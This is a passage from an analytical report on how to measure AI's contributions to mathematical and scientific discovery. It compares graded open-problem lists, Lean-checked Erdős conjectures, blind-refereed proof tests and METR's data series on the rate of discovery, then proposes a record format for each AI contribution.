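| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, with at least two independent teams having worked on it. It connects to broader questions but is not a priority for any large research programme |
| Solid result | Strong specialists would be pleased if their typical paper solved a problem like this, but few people outside the subfield would engage with it |
| Major advance | The median person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably make time to understand the outline of the solution |
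| Breakthrough | The median mathematician in any area would want to know about it, and it could be one of the year's best results in all of mathematics |

The top three tiers are based on predictions of how other mathematicians would react to a solution. They therefore describe significance, and a survey after a problem is solved could test the predictions. The lowest tier is based mainly on a problem's age and the number of teams that have tried it, which are closer to measures of difficulty. The tiers are only ordinal, since their definitions don't specify how many solid results would equal a breakthrough. When more than one tier seemed plausible, Epoch AI chose the lower one, because it would rather praise a surprisingly good solution than downgrade a problem after someone had solved it.

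Every problem has its own checking program, so nobody has to read a long proof to test an answer. Most problems require a concrete object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a polynomial with certain symmetries. Others require a construction that works for every whole number, and for these the program tests an algorithm on a selection of numbers. Passing this test is strong evidence of a general solution, but not a proof. A mathematician confirms each solution before Epoch AI adds it to the total.

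These programs can usually confirm only one kind of answer, so no submission can succeed if the object doesn't exist or is too large to check. Epoch AI estimates that this is true of 10% to 40% of the problems, or 5 to 20 out of 50. If AI solved 15, that would be a third of the solvable problems on the low estimate and half on the high one.

The programs can also be wrong. In July Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. One, graded a Breakthrough in the pilot, was to find a way to tell whether a knot can be untied by letting it pass through itself once.

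Epoch AI tests leading models four times on each problem, but it retires a problem after the first solution because later models could look the answer up. It therefore doesn't publish a percentage for each model. Readers can count the problems on the list, but not the attempts made on them. Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts in June, and it sells access to its checking programs, which lets buyers test any number of candidate answers in private. By July, OpenAI was the only buyer.

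### Solutions by tier

When The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* covered the list in August 2026, AI had solved no problems in the top two tiers. The M23 problem, solved that month, was in the Major advance tier, but Epoch AI credited the solution to humans under its attribution rule at the time. Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with solving the Hadamard matrix problem. The first AI solution, in March, was to a lowest-tier problem that is no longer on the list.

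OpenAI's December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is harder to place on the scale. The conjecture is listed as a Breakthrough, but Epoch AI's *The Smooth Four-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture* requires one particular kind of counterexample. A knot is slice if it forms the edge of a smooth disc inside a four-dimensional ball. If the conjecture were true, two knots with the same "0-surgery", a three-dimensional space built from each knot, would be either both slice or both not slice. The checking program accepts a pair of knots with the same 0-surgery if exactly one is slice. Epoch AI warned that such a pair might not exist, even though most experts believed the conjecture was false.

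OpenAI's model used other methods. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026) reports that one of the papers distinguishes its new spheres from the ordinary one with Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, while the Lean proof counts solutions to certain equations from physics. As described there, neither argument gives the program two knots to check.

The listed problem could therefore stay unsolved forever, even though AI has disproved the conjecture its grade was based on. If somebody finds the knots next year, the discovery will matter less than it would have in November, because the conjecture has already been disproved. Epoch AI's published policy covers problems that are proved unsolvable, but not conjectures that are settled by another method. As of 27 November, its change log recorded no solution to this problem. A question about whether AI solved a Breakthrough problem in 2026 could resolve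 to yes or no, depending on whether it refers to the conjecture or the listed problem.

### The hypergraph problem

The problem that AI solved in March is the best available test of whether grades given before a problem is solved hold up afterwards. It concerns hypergraphs, which are sets of points and groups of those points. Will Brian, a mathematician at UNC Charlotte, wanted to know how many points a hypergraph can have if every point is in at least one group and no selection of groups leaves more than n points in exactly one selected group. Brian and Paul Larson had shown that the maximum lies between roughly ½n log₂ n and n ln n, so for large n their lower bound was about 72% of their upper bound. The task was to raise the lower bound by a constant factor.

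Epoch AI recorded at the time that Brian graded the problem "moderately interesting" and predicted that an expert would need one to three months to solve it, that a standard specialty journal would publish the solution, and that the solution was fairly likely to lead to more mathematics. About ten people knew the problem well, and five to ten had seriously tried it. In the original write-up for Epoch AI, Brian reported a consensus that progress would take "some kind of conceptual breakthrough".

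Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained the solution to the Ramsey-style hypergraph problem from GPT-5.4 Pro. In Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, Brian called the solution exciting and said he had considered the same approach, but it had seemed hard to work out. According to *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, the AI's lower bound is close enough to the known upper bound to give a sharp formula for large n. Epoch AI noted in March that the solution fitted the assessment Brian had made before the problem was solved.

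The other models that solved the problem in Epoch AI's later tests did so in one or two of four attempts. Three slightly older models, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, failed every time. Within about one generation of models, three companies' models could solve a problem that no AI could solve before.

Epoch AI removed the problem in July, saying that it fell below the minimum bar for notability "regardless of the content of the AI solution".

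That bar had changed in the meantime. Around March, Epoch AI's call for new problems required that at least two professional mathematicians had tried a problem, that a standard specialty journal would publish a solution, and that the solution would be at least somewhat likely to generate new mathematics, but it set no minimum age. By July, the lowest tier required that a problem be ten years old and that two independent teams had worked on it. Brian and Larson wrote their paper in 2019 and published it in 2021, so the problem was too young. It may also have failed the second requirement, since most of the others who had worked on it were students or people who corresponded with Brian.

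Brian's original grade seems reasonable by the standard of the time, though Brian may have misjudged how difficult the problem was. The solution completed a piece of mathematics that specialists cared about, and Brian planned to publish it. The grade could still have been a mistake, because contributors may overrate problems from their own research, and Epoch AI pays them for the problems it accepts.

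The new rule is enough to explain the removal, because a seven-year-old problem fails a ten-year test whether or not a human or an AI has solved it. Still, changing the rule weakens the claim to preregistration. In January Epoch AI had listed five caveats that might apply to future AI solutions, partly to avoid accusations of moving the goalposts. The list covered human collaboration, earlier results in the literature, brute-force computing, faulty checking programs and the bias towards checkable problems, but not a higher bar for notability.

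Hindsight may also have influenced the choice of rule, because Epoch AI introduced it after the solution and after the much more impressive unit distance result in May. The change log records two removals for lack of significance, this one and another on 5 March, and AI had produced a solution to both problems. One innocent explanation is that a solution gives people a reason to look at a problem again. The log would look the same if Epoch AI had reviewed every unsolved problem just as carefully and kept them all.

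However, the count is biased downward if only solved problems are reviewed again. Suppose AI has solved 10 of 50 problems, and 40% of both the solved and the unsolved problems would fail a review. Reviewing the whole list would leave 6 solved problems out of 30, so the share solved would stay at 20%. Reviewing only the solved problems would leave 6 out of 46, or 13%. Epoch AI could avoid this by keeping every problem's original grade on record and publishing a separate count under each version of the rules.

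### FrontierMath Erdős

Erdős's problems became an informal test of AI in 2025, but they range from problems central to whole subfields to ones that mathematicians had forgotten until Thomas Bloom's website revived them. The site lists 1,217 problems, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked the 68 conjectures that seemed most interesting and difficult. Each had to be a problem whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. The list therefore has a single high bar instead of four tiers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had previously solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

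Models have to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. The list can therefore include general statements as well as problems that ask for a mathematical object, and models can solve a false conjecture by disproving it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, disproved a conjecture about infinite graphs that are nearly bipartite, meaning that after deleting a few edges from any finite part, two colours are enough to give neighbouring points different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such graphs could need infinitely many colours, however few deletions were allowed. The model showed that three colours always suffice if the permitted number of deletions grows slowly enough with the size of the part.

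Proofs in Lean offer certainty but take extra work. OpenAI's written proof of the unit distance result was 18 pages long, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. Solvers also get no credit in this format for showing that a conjecture implies a more famous open problem, although mathematicians might accept that as the final result on the conjecture.

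In the main test, each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. Astra also disproved a third, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because its true cost was $405. Astra had been able to exceed the limit because its prices were not yet public and the test underestimated its costs.

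Further attempts, some with larger budgets, raised the number of solved conjectures to five. They also raised the cost per solution, including failures, from about $10,000 in the main test to at least $44,000 across all attempts. The model failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures.

By 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of them in OpenAI's release that month. That is 25% of the list in about two months. This figure measures the output of all solvers on any budget, so it isn't comparable with Astra's 3%, which measures capability.

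Published solutions will also reach the training data of later models. Epoch AI's approach is to drop the problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. The five conjectures that Astra solved are among the 17 dropped problems, so it would score zero on the remaining 51. The model would be no worse, but the easiest problems would be gone. Forecasters can use scores on the shrinking list to rank models, but not to measure a trend in capability.

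### First Proof and problems with private solutions

Mathematicians can also test AI on problems whose solutions they have not published. First Proof uses questions that arose in its contributors' own research and withholds their proofs until the test is over. Each question therefore has an answer of known length that no model can have had access to.

Checking the answers was harder than the organisers expected. The first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to vet (Harvard Mathematics Department, *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*). For the second round, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and asked mathematicians to referee the answers blind. The referees either rejected an answer or rated it essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, or in need of major revisions (Harvard CMSA, *First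 Proof, Second Batch*, 2026). For seven of the ten problems, at least one answer received a passing grade.

In the third round, held in October, thirty reviewers graded five systems on ten problems with solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Wrong answers lost marks, so that systems had a reason to leave a question blank. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra on its own answered seven problems correctly for $36. ProofCouncil, software that calls Astra many times and checks its work, answered nine correctly for $1,888. A system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, made major errors in every answer it submitted.

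The same model solved 70% of these problems at $3.60 each and 3% of Bloom's at up to $300 each. Writing proofs in Lean accounts for some of the gap, but it probably matters more that mathematicians had already solved the first set with short proofs and had failed to solve the second, often for decades. A forecaster who saw only the first score would think AI was much closer to doing research mathematics than one who saw only the second.

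| | FrontierMath: Open Problems | FrontierMath Erdős | First Proof, third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 50 | 68 | 10 |
| Solution known to exist | No, and 10–40% may have none | No, but a proof or a disproof counts | Yes |
| Method of checking | A program for each problem | Lean | Expert reviewers |
| Significance graded in advance | Four tiers | One high bar | No |
| Best controlled result | No score for single models | 2 of 68 | 9 of 10 |

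Reviewers also notice flaws that a program can't. They considered the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores for exposition. But reviewers have to repeat the work for every new system. The test is also already close to its ceiling, since at least one system solved each of the ten problems. The organisers plan a fourth round for January 2027. Unless the new problems are equally hard, a change in scores could come from the difficulty of the problems rather than the ability of the systems.

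### What an advance grade misses

Bloom, Litt and Romik acknowledge that their grades partly reflect personal taste. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Bloom expects every mathematician to think some problems don't belong on the list, and Litt admits to not caring for some of them. How much this matters depends on how well other mathematicians would agree with the grades. If grades for open problems were as unreliable as journal reviews, which have a reliability of 0.34 for one rater, the average of three independent grades would have a reliability of about 0.61. But Bloom alone made the choices for FrontierMath Erdős. Epoch AI could cheaply measure the actual reliability by asking a few dozen mathematicians to grade a sample of the open problems without seeing the board's grades.

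The bias towards checkable objects is a larger problem for the four-tier list. Romik points out that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis could in principle fit the list's format, because a program can check a counterexample, but a proof could not. The hypothesis turned out to be true, so the most famous AI result of 2026 could never have appeared on the list. The same goes for the Unique Games Conjecture. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 October results and describe most of the 372 as general proofs.

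Around the time of the July launch, Romik also predicted that AI would prove at least one dramatic new result within a year, but that its breakthroughs in that period would be fairly short and lean heavily towards counterexamples and rare objects. The first part came true within months, but the second turned out to be wrong in November, when Alpöge and Claude produced a very long proof of a general statement. A mathematician who judged AI only by lists of checkable objects would have had little warning of this.

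Some of a solution's importance can't be graded in advance because it comes from the method. The answer to the unit distance problem mattered to geometers, but Bloom also values the way it brought deep results from class field theory, a branch of number theory, into combinatorics. When the task is to break a record, a solution may be less important than the problem's grade suggests, because, as Litt notes, only the solution shows whether a model had a new idea or just applied more computing power to an old one. Bloom adds that the full consequences may take years or decades to emerge.

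A second grade, given after the solution and kept alongside the first, would record what the first one missed. The first grade would show how much mathematicians wanted the answer, and the second would show how much they learned from the way it was found. If AI solutions regularly received lower second grades than human solutions to problems in the same tier, that would be evidence that AI was finding answers without adding many ideas. It could also be evidence of prejudice against AI, so the graders should not know who found the solution.

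All three lists also start from questions that people have already asked. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Litt's remark that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". An AI system that posed a question as fruitful as one of Erdős's would score nothing on any of them. Experts can't grade a question before someone asks it, so measuring the ability to pose questions requires ratings of finished work.

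### Lists for other sciences

The tier definitions would carry over to other sciences with little change, since chemists also know which results the median chemist would want to hear about. Checking the answers would be much harder. Chemistry is probably the closest to mathematics, because chemists can ask for an object, such as a catalyst that produces a given yield at a given temperature, and test it in a laboratory. Physicists could ask for a material that superconducts at room temperature and normal pressure, or use formal proofs for purely theoretical problems. Many important questions in biology are about causes, such as whether blocking a certain protein slows a disease. The list would have to include the experiment and the size of effect that counts, and a trial in patients could take years.

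Experiments also give wrong answers, which matters more when AI can supply candidates in bulk. Suppose 3% of submitted answers are right, and a test detects 80% of the right ones but also passes 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, 24 right answers and about 49 wrong ones would pass, so only a third of the accepted answers would be right. If a second laboratory independently repeated the test on those, about 19 right answers and 2 wrong ones would remain, making nearly 90% right. A list of open problems in an experimental science should therefore require at least one independent replication before it counts a problem as solved.

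Each test would take laboratory time, so the organisers would need to limit how many answers each entrant could submit, or deduct marks for wrong ones as First Proof does. They would also need a rule for retiring problems, such as an expiry date, because failed experiments can't prove that a catalyst is impossible in the way that a mathematical proof can show that an object doesn't exist. Without such a rule, problems that have no solution would slowly accumulate on the list.

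First Proof's design may be easier to copy. Laboratories could register finished but unpublished experiments, have a panel grade the importance of each question, and ask AI systems to predict the results. The answers would be available immediately, at no extra cost. This would test only prediction, and a system that did well might still be unable to design the experiments.

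## Tracking the rate of discovery over time

Grading results or problems takes experts' time. A forecaster can instead measure a whole field's output and check whether it started to grow faster once capable AI arrived. This measures the speed of the field rather than AI's own capability or output. It also avoids disputes over credit, because a theorem adds one to the total whoever proved it. If AI solves a problem that people would have solved that year anyway, the total correctly stays the same, because the field has not sped up.

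In August 2026 METR applied this approach to 22 data series in *How much has discovery accelerated?* It counted any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a more efficient version of an existing algorithm, and took January 2026 as the date from which AI's effects might be visible. METR found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear acceleration in optimisation. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

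### Looking for a change of slope

A growing field sets a new record in most years, so a record year is not evidence that AI has helped. The forecaster has to estimate what would have happened without AI. A common way is to plot the logarithm of output, which turns steady percentage growth into a straight line, and to fit

log(output) = a + b × t + c × (time since the break)

where t is the date and the last term is zero before the break. The earlier growth rate is b, and c is the change in it, so a positive c means acceleration.

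Suppose a field produced 100 results in 2023, 110 in 2024 and 121 in 2025. Continuing that 10% annual growth would give about 133 in 2026. Chance alone could easily produce a count of 146, which is 10% above the trend, but it would be unlikely to produce 200.

Even then, one year of data isn't enough to distinguish a single jump from a lasting change in the growth rate. If output jumps to 200 and then goes back to growing by 10% a year, it reaches about 290 in 2030, compared with 3,200 if it doubles every year. METR had only about seven months of data after January 2026, and it calls its findings "very loose observations".

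METR used the same break date for every series, so it could not pick the date that made each one look most dramatic. But AI may have begun to matter at different times in different fields.

### Vulnerabilities and submissions

The table converts some of METR's figures to annual rates. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker misuse it. cURL is a program for transferring data, and OpenSSL is a library for encrypting it.

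| Series | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 rate as a multiple of 2025's |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL vulnerabilities | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 |
| cURL vulnerabilities | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 |
| Firefox vulnerabilities | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 |
| Microsoft vulnerabilities | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 |
| Combinatorics papers submitted to arXiv | 368 a month | 743 in July | 2.0 |

The increases are too large to be chance, but they don't show how much of the growth is due to AI. Only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927 reports mention AI. METR linked 15 of cURL's 36 reports to AI, 14 of them because the finder worked for an AI security company. Without those 15, cURL's rate would still be nearly five times its 2025 rate. Perhaps many finders use AI without saying so, or worried companies are paying for more searches of every kind.

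The acceleration is also much smaller among vulnerabilities that attackers have used. The security firm VulnCheck found that 45% more vulnerabilities were reported in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more were known to have been exploited. Weighting vulnerabilities by consequence, by counting only the exploited ones, removes more than three quarters of the increase.

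Exploitation is an imperfect measure of a discovery's importance, however. Attackers may not use a flaw until months or years after its discovery, so the exploited count may still catch up. If defenders find and fix a dangerous flaw before anyone exploits it, it never enters the count, so the most useful discoveries would be missing. Severity ratings avoid this problem. In general, METR found less acceleration among the more severe vulnerabilities, but cURL was an exception. Its low-severity reports rose from 7 in 2025 to 22 by late June, and all others rose from 2 to 14.

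The number of papers is the fastest-changing series in mathematics. arXiv received 377 combinatorics submissions in January 2026, close to the 2025 monthly average, and the monthly number had almost doubled by July. Random variation in counts this large would be only about 5% a month. But METR does not treat submissions as a measure of discoveries. If AI halves the time it takes to write a paper, people may publish results they would once have left unpublished, or split one result into two papers. Submissions would then double without any increase in what mathematicians know.

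### Lists that rarely change

Each solution to a famous problem clearly matters, but lists of these problems have too few solutions to show a trend. METR split David Hilbert's problems of 1900 into 28 entries, and the last dated solution is from 1998. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, had 17 solutions, of which 13 came by 2010 and none involved AI.

The problems on Ben Green's list of 100, mostly in number theory and combinatorics, are being solved a little faster. Mathematicians solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. There were three more solutions in 2026 by mid-August, two of them with AI, although one of the AI-assisted solutions settled only half of a problem. At the earlier rate, we would expect 1.2 solutions in that part of 2026, with about an 11% chance of three or more. It would have taken four solutions for the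 corresponding chance to fall below 5%.

A list of problems that are rarely solved can still reveal a very large change in the rate of discovery. When METR published its study, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 26 years. Bischoff notes in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that by mid-September OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November. Even if the true rate had been one solution every five years, the chance of two in about three months would be well under 1%.

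The other lists add less confirmation than one might expect because they overlap. The Riemann hypothesis is also on Hilbert's list and on Stephen Smale's 1998 list, which includes the Navier–Stokes problem too. A forecaster who added up the solved problems on each list would count solutions to these two problems as five.

### The Erdős problems as a weak baseline

The Erdős problems seem to avoid both weaknesses, since there are more than a thousand and each is a definite question. But their solutions are hard to date. Thomas Bloom's website records when a problem's status changed, but Bloom warns that somebody may have solved it weeks or decades earlier. When an AI system finds an old solution in the literature, as Aletheia did several times, the status changes only then.

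METR instead used the year of the paper that the website cites for each solution. This dates old solutions roughly correctly, but a year alone can't show whether a change came before or after January 2026. METR therefore describes the series as very weak evidence.

The chart shows the number of solutions rising in 2024 and again in 2026, when many are credited to AI. METR has no good explanation for the first increase. Bloom's website, launched in 2023, may have led people to work on problems they would not otherwise have seen, or some mathematicians may already have been using AI without mentioning it.

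The answer determines the baseline. Suppose people solved 20 problems a year until 2023, 40 a year in 2024 and 2025, and 80 in 2026. Output in 2026 would be four times the long-run rate but only twice the rate of the previous two years. If the rate was already doubling every two years for reasons unrelated to AI, we would have expected 80 anyway.

### Records whose steps have no fixed worth

Some fields track the best result so far instead of counting discoveries. These records are easy to date and hard to dispute, but one improvement may take far more insight than another. Records also tend to improve with the number of attempts.

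The rank of an elliptic curve is a clear case. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, and its rank is the number of independent families of solutions that are whole numbers or fractions. Mathematicians want to know whether ranks have an upper limit, so they look for curves of ever higher rank:

| Rank at least | Date | Time since the previous record |
|---|---|---|
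| 28 | 2006 | |
| 29 | August 2024 | 18 years |
| 30 | 20 August 2026 | 2 years |
| 31 | 23 August 2026 | 3 days |
| 32 | By 17 October 2026 | 8 weeks |

Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell found the curves of rank 30 and 31 with an internal version of Claude, using what Bischoff calls a relatively simple prompt. Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li reached rank 32.

This series looks more like a single jump than a lasting rise in the rate of discovery, although on a chart it resembles an enormous acceleration. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, all the new curves come from a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a particular surface in the right way. Li, who also found several new surfaces that work, estimates that people have now searched about 10 billion billion curves. Three of them have rank 32 or more. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the three, had half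 expected a new record every week after August, but by 19 November nobody had reached 33. The series is also little evidence of whether ranks have a limit, since Combes saw no sign that anyone, human or computer, had an idea for settling that.

Training-speed contests have a better unit, because halving the time doubles the speed. The nanoGPT contest is to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. METR cites an estimate that training became about 700 times faster between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times faster each year. Five of the improvements are credited to AI, and they account for a fairly small share of the total. There was little progress from January to August 2025 and regular progress from September, so any change in the rate of progress came before METR's break. In a similar contest to train an image classifier, an AI system from Hiverge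 cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which was not an unusually large improvement for that contest.

The other practical series showed no acceleration either. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and its developers credit a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. The Hutter Prize for compressing a large piece of Wikipedia has had no new record since October 2023. Gurobi, a commercial program for problems such as scheduling, became 13% faster in its 2024 release and 0.6% faster in 2025. Its developer reports gains once a year, so METR could not yet see any effect from 2026.

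### What happened to the finding on optimisation

METR's last optimisation series was the matrix multiplication exponent, ω. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ operations, and ω is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. In August METR wrote that every step in the record was a human proof and that there was no sign of acceleration.

That was out of date within three days. On 17 August Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. They designed a better search procedure themselves and then had AlphaEvolve refine it. The refinement contributed about 40% of the gain. On 6 October Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, lowered the bound by less than 0.00002. The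 same day, OpenAI's release included a proof that ω is at most 2.25.

| Date | Upper bound on ω | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 | |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 0.4319 |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | 0.0041 |
| 17 August 2026 | 2.371177 | 0.0002 |
| 6 October 2026 (Zadeh) | 2.371159 | 0.00002 |
| 6 October 2026 (OpenAI) | 2.25 | 0.1212 |

OpenAI's improvement was about 28 times as large as all the progress from 1990 to August 2026 combined. On 24 November the company proved that no method can do better, so the matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is exactly 2.25 and the series has ended. Maier (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that several human researchers have since reproduced or extended the October bound.

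The end of the series also changes how the earlier steps look. In 1990 the gap to the true value was 0.1255, and the next 34 years of work closed about 3% of it. Many researchers had expected the true value to be 2, which would have meant a larger gap.

Two other old records fell in the same weeks. Since the 1960s, the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, had taken about n log n operations for n numbers. Harvey and van der Hoeven's *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* had reached the same rate for multiplying n-digit integers, confirming a conjecture from 1971. In October OpenAI beat n log n for both. Aaronson put the new power of the logarithm at about 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". For a Fourier transform of a billion numbers, that would save about one operation in three trillion. In November OpenAI lowered the power for the Fourier transform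 to one half, which would save more than four fifths of the operations, and proved that no lower power is possible.

These savings ignore constant factors, which are fixed multipliers on the running time. In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik (2026) calls most of the new algorithms "galactic" because their constant factors are too large for the algorithms to be useful at any practical size. Maier also expects the matrix result to make no difference to practical computing.

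METR's finding therefore needs to be stated separately for theoretical limits on algorithms and for software that people run. Progress on the theoretical limits has accelerated more sharply than any of METR's other optimisation series. For software, the August finding still stands, since none of the autumn's results made a chess program or a scheduling program faster. The two kinds of record arguably never belonged together, because improving a bound on ω requires proving a new theorem, while training-contest records can improve through many small engineering gains.

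### Series for experimental science

METR's study has no series for physics, chemistry or biology, and METR notes that most scientists' work can't be reduced to one number. A forecaster could try several measures, but those closest to real benefits take longest to show a change. The lags below are rough estimates.

| Series | What an increase would show | Lag after a discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that use AI | More research with AI | Months |
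| Independently replicated findings | More results that hold up | One to five years |
| New drugs entering human trials | More candidates that seem worth testing | Two to six years |
| Approved drugs | More treatments that work | Ten years or more |
| Unit costs of technologies | Cheaper products | Several years to decades |

Replicated findings are probably the best compromise, but nobody keeps a complete record of them, and laboratories tend to repeat the most famous experiments. An organisation could build a usable series by randomly sampling each year's findings and paying independent laboratories to repeat them. Existing evidence on AI consists mostly of individual cases. Stanford HAI, for example, lists three areas of biomedicine in which researchers have validated the work of Google's AI Co-Scientist.

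Approved drugs are easy to count, but American regulators approve only around 50 a year, so chance alone produces swings of about seven. An increase to 60 would not be clear evidence of faster discovery. Approvals also come years after the discoveries behind them, and drugs approved in 2027 will mostly reflect discoveries from before 2020.

Unit costs, such as the price of a solar panel per watt, cover many technologies and go back decades. METR shows a selection from a database of 66 technologies on a logarithmic chart, where steady improvement appears as a straight line. Those series stop in 2013, so they can serve only as a baseline from before modern AI. Costs also fall without any discovery when factories grow or materials become cheaper, and cost data are noisy. Suppose a cost has been falling by 10% a year, with random shocks of about 10% that persist. If AI increased the rate of decline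 to 15%, the difference would take about twelve years to stand out from the noise.

### Why some fields sped up more than others

METR suggests four possible reasons for the uneven acceleration: spending on AI, how hard the work is for language models, how much people disclose, and the quality of the data.

Spending probably explains part of the rise in vulnerabilities found. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would donate up to $100 million worth of access to its model Mythos Preview for finding and fixing them. Discovery in other fields might speed up too if they received similar sums. But spending can't be the whole explanation, because people have also used a great deal of AI on the nanoGPT contest, and the AI researcher Jerry Tworek remarked on how little had come of it.

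Difficulty is harder to assess. Having answers that a computer can easily check doesn't seem to explain where AI does best, because chess programs and training contests have them as well as proofs. How much is left to find may be a better explanation. Large programs contain many flaws that nobody has looked for, whereas Stockfish's developers have been testing small improvements for more than a decade. If so, the surge in vulnerabilities found could fade as the easier ones run out. METR had expected more from optimisation, partly because Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported in January 2026 that a simple model with very little computing had beaten the record on all five problems they tried.

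Inaccurate dates may be hiding an acceleration in the Erdős problems, but poor data doesn't explain the results for Stockfish or Gurobi, which have some of the cleanest data in the study.

Undisclosed discoveries are the most serious problem, because the companies with the strongest models also have reasons to keep their best algorithms private. METR quotes a few improvements these companies have announced, including a 1% cut in the training time of Google's Gemini and a gain of more than 15% in the efficiency of text generation by an OpenAI model. Neither appears in any of the seven series. As mentioned earlier, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which also suggests faster progress inside companies than the public record shows. Anthropic has limited how much its public model Fable 5 helps with developing frontier language models, which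 may also have slowed public work on training.

In mathematics the companies do publish, but on dates they choose. OpenAI's collection held 722 papers on 6 October and, according to 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), 730 on 25 November. A monthly count would show a large spike followed by almost nothing, although the later papers include the final answer on matrix multiplication. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP conjecture, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. The timing could be a coincidence, but it seems more likely that OpenAI already had a proof and published it in response.

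Companies can also hold results back entirely, as cryptography shows. In late November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he was virtually certain AI companies had unpublished breakthroughs in breaking codes. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and said they were withholding their methods. A series built from published algorithms would miss both discoveries.

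Outsiders can't correct for this without information from the companies. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects progress. The most useful addition for a discovery series would be the date on which a model first produced each result, along with the date of release. Companies could report monthly totals without describing the results, and an auditor could check the totals. A forecaster could then tell whether a spike came from faster discovery or from the release of a backlog.

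## Combining the measures and writing forecast questions

Success rates don't measure how significant the successes are, and grades don't account for the number of attempts. An organisation tracking AI discoveries can cover both by recording the same details about every contribution and summarising the records later.

### A record for each contribution

The record should give the field, how people checked the result, how autonomously the AI worked, and the attempts and their cost. It should also give the grade experts assigned the problem in advance, their ratings of the finished result, the spread of those ratings, and the dates when a new panel will re-rate the result. The date a model first produced the result should be listed separately from the date of release. The table shows these entries for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

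| Entry | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Field | Number theory |
| First produced | Unknown |
| Released | 20 November 2026 |
| Checked | In Lean, with several independent checkers, by 21 November |
| Grade in advance | Millennium Prize Problem since 2000; no notability tier |
| Expert ratings and spread | No panel has graded it; spread unknown |
| Autonomy | Joint work; who supplied which ideas is unknown |
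| Attempts | Unknown |
| Cost | Unknown |
| Human understanding | Incomplete in December 2026 |
| Dates for re-rating | 2031 and 2036 |

The entry on checking is unusually strong. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four tests for such proofs eight days before the release, so nobody could have adapted the tests to this one. The Lean and Mathlib communities explained how the proof passed the tests. Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same file, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including two with a formal guarantee, based on set theory, that they won't accept an invalid argument.

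At about the same time, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by a human author, Alessandro Masullo. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. The two proofs would look alike in a record that had no entry for checking.

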